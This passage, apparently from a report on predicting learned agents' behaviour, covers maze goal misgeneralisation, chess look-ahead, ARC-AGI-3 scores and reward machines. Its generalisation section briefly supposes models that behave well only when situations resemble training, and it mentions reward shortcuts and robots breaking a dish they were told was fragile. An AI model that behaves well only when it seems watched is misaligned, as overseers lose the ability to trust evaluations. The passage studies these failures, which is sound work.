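Similar scores don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) tried to make separately trained agents act alike. Their method trains two value estimates and makes the agent's choices more random wherever the estimates disagree, which stops each run from committing early to an arbitrary preference. Across 18 simulated control tasks, the method cut the differences between runs by up to a factor of 100 and the variance in returns by around half, though the agents needed somewhat more practice.

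In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that scores and behaviour can vary separately. They trained a small language model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle that involves reaching a target using four given numbers. The model had already learned from examples to admit when its answer was wrong, but the reward now depended only on solving the puzzle. The 20 finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The standard deviation of the admission rate was 3.9 times that of the solve rate.

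Tiny differences were enough to cause this. In one test, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects rounding. The rate of admitting failure ranged from 19% to 85% across six such settings. In another test, they continued training from the same half-trained model ten times with different random choices. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures, the widest range in eight tests of this kind.

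Feng and colleagues then tried a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question." When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should use it, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When the examples tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 finished models followed the rule perfectly. Behaviours therefore drift when training does not determine them. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting behaviour on failed answers reduced the drift, but in the smaller models it also lowered the share of puzzles solved.

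Training leaves a great deal open about new situations, and a forecaster has to work out how the agent will fill the gap.

### Mazes with two objects

Jason Brown and Edward Young studied this problem in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents see an image of a small maze from above. In the simplest training, the maze contains one object, such as a red cross. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each step that doesn't reach it gives a reward of −0.1. The walls and positions change each episode, but the object stays the same.

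The objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), so there were 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then made eight copies of every agent and trained each copy further on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This gave 96 agents with two stages of training, and 108 in all. For a later part of the study, they added 190 agents that had also seen distractors, objects that had no effect on the reward, which brought the total to 298.

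In the tests, each maze contained two different objects. Some objects had a colour or shape, such as green or a circle, that had never been a goal for any agent. The 24 objects made 276 possible pairs, and every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Brown and Young recorded how often each agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

None of the 108 agents had ever faced a choice between two objects. They could have wandered about, or preferred one object to another in ways that made no overall sense. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses between objects A and B with probability

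$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores could fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs, then used them to predict which item it would prefer in each remaining pair, leaving out near-ties. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained into them. But the scores came from watching the same agent make other choices, so this result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted those preferences from the training.

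### What the agents preferred

Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond mainly went to red objects. Black mattered least, perhaps because the walls of the maze were black too.

The ranking of shape above colour may not hold in other mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the yellow gem, so a prediction based on that ranking would have been wrong.

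Earlier goals also had lasting effects. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds far more than an agent trained only on the red cross, even though going to them earned no reward in the second stage. Agents trained on a wider variety of features also tended to go to more of the test objects.

When the two goals shared a feature, training strengthened the agent's response to that feature and hindered learning about the new one. An agent that has learned to go to red things already does well when its goal becomes a red cross, so it has little reason to learn about crosses. Psychologists have found the same effect in animals and call it blocking. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light.

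As a result, swapping the order of the two stages often changed an agent's preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but had no strong effect if they didn't.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

Brown and Young wanted to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without watching the agent. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, $w$, and simulates how training would change them.

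1. Describe each object by a list $\phi$ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and 0 everywhere else.
2. Give each object the value $v = \phi \cdot S w$. The table $S$ sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how far learning about one feature spills over to another.
3. For a maze with one object, set the probability that the agent reaches it to $p = \sigma(v)$.
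4. Simulate a stage of training by changing $w$ in 100 small steps, each in the direction that most increases $p + \tau h(p)$. The term $h(p)$ is largest when $p$ is 0.5, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and $\tau$ sets its weight.
5. If there is a second stage, start it from the $w$ that the first one produced.
6. Use the final values to predict how often the agent will reach either object, or neither, in each test.

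The table $S$, the weight $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ consist of 57 numbers in total, which are the same for every agent. Brown and Young chose them by repeatedly comparing the predictions with what real agents did and adjusting the numbers to reduce the error.

The simulated training has a simple solution when there are no distractors. Each step changes $w$ by an amount proportional to

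$$(1 - \tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))\,S^{\top}\phi$$

so learning stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, which corresponds to reaching the goal about 81% of the time. If the goal is worth less than that at the start of a stage, its features share the increase.

A simplified example shows how this produces the effects seen in the mazes. Suppose that the values of all features start at 0 and are learned equally fast without spilling over, and that learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1.

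| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.5, so a red cross is worth 0.5 when the second stage begins. The second stage splits the remaining 0.5 equally between red and cross, so cross ends at half the value it would have had without the first stage. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the stages swaps the values of diamond and cross.

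In the fitted model, the agent learns some features faster than others. The cross has a strength of 8.9, the plus and ring about 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. Most shapes are stronger than any colour, but red is stronger than the diamond, which fits the odd preference of the agent trained on a red diamond.

### How good were the forecasts?

With the 57 numbers fitted to all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 87.71% of clear cases. Leaving out episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.03%. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.28% of clear cases, or 71.69% without those episodes.

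A stricter test is to fit the method to one kind of training and use it on another. For this test, Brown and Young report a loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed ones. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0.

| Prediction method | Fitted to all agents | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|
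| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method cut the loss by about half for agents trained in two stages, even though it had been fitted only to agents trained in one. It did even better for agents trained with distractors. Any method that gives each object a single score will have some error. Even scores fitted directly to each agent's choices, which take 7,152 numbers, left a loss of 0.092.

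Surprisingly, ignoring the order of the stages (second row) hardly increased the loss, although order clearly affected some agents. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the differences between agents, and that their method may not fully capture its effect.

Their setting was deliberately simple, with one type of network, one training method and at most two stages. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that a second agent with the same training might have had different preferences. If so, no description of the training could perfectly predict both agents' preferences.

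The method also needs a list of the features that might matter. This was easy for the mazes because the researchers had made the objects from colours and shapes, but few people would have thought to list the height of the opponent's paddle in Pong. The strengths of green and the circle came from watching agents in the tests, so the method can't predict how an agent will treat a feature without data on that feature.

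### Does it help to look inside the network?

A forecaster could instead study how the trained network selects actions. Importance maps were little help in Pong because they showed which parts of the screen affected the agent's actions but not why. Newer methods change the network's internal values and measure the effect on its output, which gives better evidence about what those values do.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to Leela's network without its search. The network might pick moves by rules of thumb, or it might have learned to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

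This version of Leela keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a slightly altered position, then copied the values for one square from the altered position into the original. Most squares had little effect, but the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply had a much larger one. Replacing that square's values in one of the later layers lowered the odds of the correct move, on average, by enough to take a 50% probability down to 13%.

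They also trained a simple program to read the player's next move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy of the network with random weights. The network had evidently learned some form of look-ahead, although nobody had programmed it to. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves ahead, but the distance depended heavily on the position.

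Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found an agent that plans much further ahead. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. The network's internal values predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance, and changing those values changed its actions. The researchers also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level because this gives the network more time to compute its plan.

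These results suggest that people could forecast an agent's moves by reading its plan. In chess, however, Leela's network often doesn't choose the move its look-ahead finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate.

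The look-ahead still worked in these positions. The next move could be read from the network up to 79% of the time, and disrupting the look-ahead made the correct move less likely. As in CoinRun, two parts of the same network were inconsistent with each other. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's estimate of the game's result was better after the correct move than after the move it chose.

In 87% of the puzzles, the correct line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers biased it towards safe play. To test this, they shifted the internal values near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had previously missed and missed 129 that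 it had previously solved.

When Sandmann and colleagues tested these positions with the search that produces Leela's training data, the search favoured the correct move 99.4% of the time, so the mistakes did not come from a bad training target. The positions had probably never come up in training, and a preference for safety that makes sense in most games carried over to them. The full program finds the right moves when it searches long enough.

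A researcher who found the look-ahead and predicted that the network would play a simple checkmate would often have been wrong. Sandmann and colleagues say that finding such a mechanism is not enough to predict behaviour, because something else in the network may override it. They discovered the network's preference for safe moves only after collecting thousands of its mistakes, but knowing about it should now make similar mistakes easier to predict.

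### When training carries over in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to be honest or to respect limits. They can train it on only a small share of the situations it will encounter, and have to hope that the behaviour carries over to the rest.

Training sometimes carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older versions of Anthropic's model Claude to advise people who face ethical dilemmas. In a test that put the model itself into fictional dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell almost to zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. A developer with only the test score could not have told which kind of training the model had received.

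Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that training of this kind often carries over poorly to new situations. Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that show one way this can happen. A model may contain several patterns of behaviour and follow each of them some of the time. Training can then change how often the model follows each pattern without changing the patterns themselves. If pattern $i$ has probability $w_i$ and earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks, the model's average reward is $\bar r = \sum_i w_i r_i$. Each $w_i$ depends on an adjustable number $\eta_i$, and training changes that number at the rate

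$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Patterns that earn more reward than average become more common, and in the long run only those with the highest reward remain. The formula doesn't include how a pattern behaves on other tasks.

In the main experiment, a small language model learned two patterns, called Alice and Bob. Every prompt was a multiple-choice science question with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the reverse. Each response begins with the name of the pattern the model is following. After training on equal numbers of examples of each pattern, the model used each name about half the time.

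Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on questions labelled B. The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model had not lost the knowledge it needed. Training on label B had the opposite effect. The result also held for larger models, and when the two sets were distinguished by the kind of question instead of by an artificial label.

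Someone who knew only the reward and the training questions would probably have expected accuracy to rise under both labels. They would also have needed to know what the model had learned beforehand to predict the collapse. Similarly, Brown and Young needed to know an agent's first goal to predict its choices after the second.

Barzdukas and colleagues planted the patterns themselves, so their experiments don't show how often ordinary training creates something similar. But language models can often tell a test from real use, so a model might learn to behave well only in situations that look like training. Retraining it regularly on new tasks may not solve this. In another of their experiments, which used tasks dated from 2024 to 2027, a model trained on the 2025 tasks still underperformed on those from 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks fixed its performance for that year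 but did not improve it for 2027.

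## Can AI systems now work out an unfamiliar game without being told the rules?

Further training can help a language model cope with a new task, but the model can also try to work out how the task works while doing it. ARC-AGI-3 tests this ability directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, made 135 small video games for it. Players get no instructions, rules or stated goal.

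*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and chooses one action per turn. The possible actions are five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Each game uses only some of them, and the player has to find out what they do. The main sign of success is reaching the next level. The first level is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. An AI system gets a short prompt that tells it to win and to reply with an action.

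The designers tried to make knowledge of other games useless by leaving out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The designers also ran programs that made random moves, and aimed for levels that such a program would solve less than once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed lucky wins on the first level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished.

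The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder and share few mechanics with the public ones. The Atari agents that failed on altered games had practised the originals for weeks of playing time, whereas a language model has not seen the hidden games before, and its weights don't change while it plays them.

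### Counting moves

The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI system took, $a$, with the number a person needed, $h$. For $h$, the foundation takes roughly the median among the people who finished that level on their first attempt:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5. Suppose an agent finishes the first level in as many actions as the person, the second in twice as many and the third in four times as many, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

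$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{16}}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{1.6875}{15} \approx 11\%$$

This agent has finished three of the five levels, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a system can't play at all. A system can only score 100% by finishing every level of every game, because the foundation caps each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. But a system with a perfect score may not have matched people on every level, because extra speed on one level can make up for slowness on another.

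The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but this means only that at least two people out of ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Before releasing the full benchmark in March 2026, the foundation held a contest with three hidden games. The winner, StochasticGoose, used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58%. According to the foundation, it tried as many actions as possible to find a winning combination. When the full benchmark came out, no leading language model scored above 0.5%.

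The table shows some later results for commercial models on the hidden games. The standard harness is the foundation's own software, which works the same way for every model. The provider's harness uses the memory features that the developer built for its model.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
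| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and most of the later scores are in ARC Prize's *Results*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the latest standard-harness scores, from the results the foundation announced on 4 December. It also reports the outcome of the foundation's competition, whose winning systems are open source and can run offline. The best of them, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

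Many smaller or cheaper models can still hardly play. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, solves 96.5% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. In both of these older tests, a system infers a rule from a few example pictures and doesn't have to explore. The same model scores 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the differences between models may come from the harness, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes scores from both kinds.

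ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider's harness and the most reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people, even in games they could solve. Astra was much more expensive than a person, however. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

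### Solving a level without learning the game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded attempts by two earlier models, both of which scored under 0.5%. The foundation wrote out a strategy for each game, used AI tools to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to copy a picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. By its sixth action, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen that one key turned the bucket and another used the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

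The models also mistook the games for ones they already knew, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, even though the designers had kept familiar symbols out. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as a version of Breakout. In these cases, knowing other games made the models play worse.

In a third kind of failure, a model finished a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus decided that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered. As in CoinRun, the mistake showed only when the level changed, but Opus formed its wrong theory within a few dozen moves and without any change to its weights.

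ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models, but OpenAI later found that the standard harness was partly responsible. OpenAI's engineers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games in July and saw that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so about 40 pictures would reach that limit.

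OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its private reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it (compaction). GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Forgetting could explain some of what ARC Prize saw in GPT-5.5. In a game about mirrored movement, that model identified the mirror effect but then returned to guesses that the game was Tetris or Frogger. Forgetting doesn't explain why Opus failed the game with the click, because Opus carried the same wrong theory into the second level.

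### Writing down how a game works

GPT-6 Astra keeps unusually precise notes. According to ARC Prize, it invents a shorthand for each game and uses it to record where objects are, how they affect one another and what it plans to do. In a game with coloured mechanisms that change length, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Another note stored the locations of the controls so the model didn't have to find them again.

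A few lines like these can replace thousands of coloured cells while keeping the parts of the task's structure that matter for the next move. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but they were less exact and less dense. Nobody seems to have tested how well Astra plays without its shorthand, so the notes may be as much a result of its understanding as a cause of it.

Astra went further when it could also run code. ARC Prize tried it with PRO-LONG, a harness that includes a protected space for running programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to model the guards' patrols. A fourth program compared the predicted state of the game with the screen so that Astra could catch errors in its model.

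These programs resemble a classical chess program, with written rules and a search through possible moves, except that a language model wrote them during the game. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system for board and card games, in which a language model turns a description of the rules and some sample play into Python code, and a conventional planner searches for good moves. Astra had no such description and had to discover the rules.

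People can read such programs and notes, and may be able to predict the agent's next moves from them. MuZero also learned a model of each game, but stored it in the weights of a network. With the standard harness, Astra can keep information only in notes that testers can see. Astra plays best with the provider's harness, which also preserves reasoning that OpenAI keeps private, so outsiders can check less of what it relies on.

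### One model, very different scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

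With the standard harness, a little reasoning halved the score compared with none. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. Extrapolating from the results at "low" and above would have wrongly predicted a very poor score without reasoning. With the provider's harness, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. The scores from "low" to "maximum" differed by about one of the 55 games, each worth 1.8 percentage points. The highest setting was the cheapest with either harness.

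Astra needed both the memory and its own abilities to reach 99.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of memory, even on the easier public games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* instead attributes the 99.9% to the software. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its customers, because it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup makes comparisons fair, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, and it now publishes both kinds of score. The relevant score for judging how reliable an agent will be in use is the one from the harness the user plans to run.

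The choice of harness affects which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness but loses by about two points with the providers' own harnesses.

A harness can also help a lot in one game and not at all in another. Researchers at Duke University built one that let a model search its past observations by running code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with this harness and zero without it on a variant of a game called TR87. On another game, BP35, the model scored zero both times. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that a harness made for known games doesn't carry over to new ones. However, TR87 is not among the three games that the foundation names as the harness's targets, so both games may have been new to the harness. If so, it carried over to one new game and failed on the other, and an average of the two scores would predict neither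 result.

### Can AI beat a new video game?

Julian Togelius and colleagues have argued that AI systems still can't play a game they have never seen. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their reasons. Agents trained by reinforcement learning become experts in the exact game they practised, but a change of colour or position can make them fail. Planners are more general but need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern games don't offer. Language models have learned from text rather than from sequences of game states and actions, and when they succeed, it is often because people have built elaborate software for that particular game.

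The experiments on altered Atari games agree with the criticism of reinforcement learning. The criticism of language models no longer holds for games like those in ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra finished every level of 55 games that the foundation had kept hidden, using a harness from its provider that gave it a better memory but no information about any game. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with almost no supporting software. Planners need a game's makers to supply a simulator, but Astra's programs for the maze game suggest that a model could write its own.

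Togelius and colleagues set a higher standard than ARC-AGI-3. They want a system that learns any new game from scratch in about the time a skilled person takes, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or huge amounts of simulated play. People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes, and nothing in the game moves until the player acts. OpenAI points to results on longer games. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, and it completed a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. But the internet is full of advice on Pokémon, and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel, so neither result shows how fast a model would learn a long game with unfamiliar rules.

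### How new were the games?

Astra did not learn to play from reward alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Like other language-model agents, Astra was first trained on a vast amount of text. Its ARC-AGI-3 results therefore show that a system with this background can infer the structure of a new task, but they can't show how much of that ability came from text and how much from reward.

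The hidden games were new but used the same format as the public ones, so anyone could study the public games and generate thousands of similar ones for training. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with its older puzzles, by accident or on purpose. While testing a version of Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct colours for the numbers in a puzzle, although the prompt hadn't mentioned colours. ARC Prize reports no such sign for Astra, and the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, which should make such training less useful.

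The rules of these games also never change, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize itself says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports that the same models do much worse at controlling a simulated humanoid robot in a test by the company Artificial Analysis. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in rooms with different layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 46.1 points out of 100. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine.

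The models mainly had trouble gripping objects, so these failures are little evidence of whether they understood the tasks. But in a separate experiment, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told that it was fragile. Software also made a large difference here. When another group let Astra stand bottles upright with real robot arms, it succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original controls and in all ten with improved ones.

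## Does building in task structure make learned agents more reliable?

GPT-6 Astra worked out the structure of each ARC-AGI-3 game for itself and sometimes wrote it down as a program. Designers can instead supply some of the structure before or during training. The debate over whether they should has mostly been about performance. Reliability is a separate matter, because a built-in rule can be worth having even if it never raises the score.

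### The case for leaving structure out

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that building in researchers' knowledge of a problem always helps at first, but that progress then levels off and a more general method overtakes this approach once computing becomes cheap enough. Its evidence is the history of AI in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton recommends building in only general ways of discovering structure, above all search and learning, because these keep improving with more computing power.

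The chess example is less clear than Sutton suggests. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over human understanding, but its engineers built in many evaluation terms from chess books. He also accepts that modern vision networks have a few built-in assumptions, such as convolution.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) go further. They suggest that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. For example, an agent that earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, drive vehicles, persuade people to help and build a company to collect as many as possible. They present this as a conjecture and don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need. They also accept that some knowledge may have to be innate, since a newborn gazelle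 has to run from a lion before it has had time to learn to.

Critics have objected to both the paper's argument and its use of a single reward. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim so vague that it means almost nothing, and says the paper repeats it instead of offering specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal reply, favours rewards with several components over a single number that represents every objective.

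Even if the hypothesis is true, it is only about ability. The pebble collector would be extremely capable, but the argument doesn't imply that its designer would approve of how it got the pebbles. The hypothesis also depends on the environment requiring the right abilities. In the original Pong, for example, agents could follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Supporters could fairly answer that Pong is too simple, and that such shortcuts would fail in a richer environment.

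### The case for building it in

Blüml and colleagues (2025) argue that agents trained on pixels often choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. They consider built-in assumptions about objects and relations a partial remedy, since their object-centric agents coped better with altered games but still fell short of people. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar case for human-like planning. Zhao's agents focus on the few parts of a situation that matter for the current decision and split long tasks into shorter ones, which helped them in situations outside their training. But Zhao also found that most planners of this kind accept the subgoals they generate, including impossible ones, and so added another component that learns to reject subgoals the agent can't reach.

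Recent performance results mostly favour Sutton. General-purpose language models went from under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 within eight months, and Stockfish's developers replaced their hand-written evaluation with a neural network. DeLong (2025) reprints Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and asks which problems its lesson holds for. It may not hold where one rare failure would outweigh the benefit of a high average score. More computing tends to raise the average, but it doesn't guarantee that the failure can't happen.

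### Rewards written as state machines

A programmer who writes a reward usually knows what stages the task has, but the agent receives only the resulting number. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent access to the stages as well. A reward machine has a few states that record progress through the task. Events in the environment move it from one state to another, and each move can produce a reward.

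In their main example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Robot reaches the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Robot reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Robot steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

After any other event, the machine stays in the same state and gives no reward. The agent receives the machine's state along with its own position, because position alone doesn't show whether it has coffee.

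The agent can also learn from what would have happened in another state. Suppose the robot wanders into the office without coffee. It earns nothing, but the training software can look up the reward for the same step with coffee, which is 1. The software trains the robot on that too, so the robot starts learning the way to the office before it has found the coffee.

The machine can also generate extra rewards for progress. Adding such rewards by hand could easily create another boat race, so Toro Icarte and colleagues use a formula that leaves the best policy unchanged:

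$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

Here $u$ and $u'$ are the machine's states before and after the step, and $\Phi$ gives each state a number. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, $\Phi$ is −0.9 without coffee, −1 with coffee and 0 at the end. The extra rewards add 0.9 to the return of every policy, so they make no policy more attractive than before. A robot that steps on a decoration before fetching the coffee gets the 0.9 at once. One that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 per step, which adds up to a return of 0.9. One that delivers the coffee gets 0.9 on top of its usual return. In the experiments, these extra rewards helped in simple grids but not in tasks with continuous movement.

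In a harder test, a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Agents that learned from the "what if" experiences completed nine laps on average. A standard learner that also received the machine's state, but learned only from what actually happened, was no better than random after 30 million steps.

Another version used the structure to learn a separate skill for each stage and did worse, completing about six laps. The robot ran at full speed to each point and overshot, because each skill was trained only to finish its own stage quickly. This version did best on a second task, where the robot only had to run a long way in one direction.

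Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the "what if" method finds the best policy if the agent keeps its estimates in a table and tries every action in every situation infinitely often. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. The method also needs more computation per step, and a reward machine can't express a task that requires counting without a fixed limit. Even a correct machine only specifies the reward, so it doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation.

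The machine also depends on software that detects events. If a sensor reports coffee by mistake, the machine moves to "has coffee" and rewards the robot for arriving without any. Even a good sensor's reports can be unreliable. Suppose it detects coffee 90% of the time when there is some, raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none, and only one square in 20 has coffee. Then only 49% of its coffee reports are correct.

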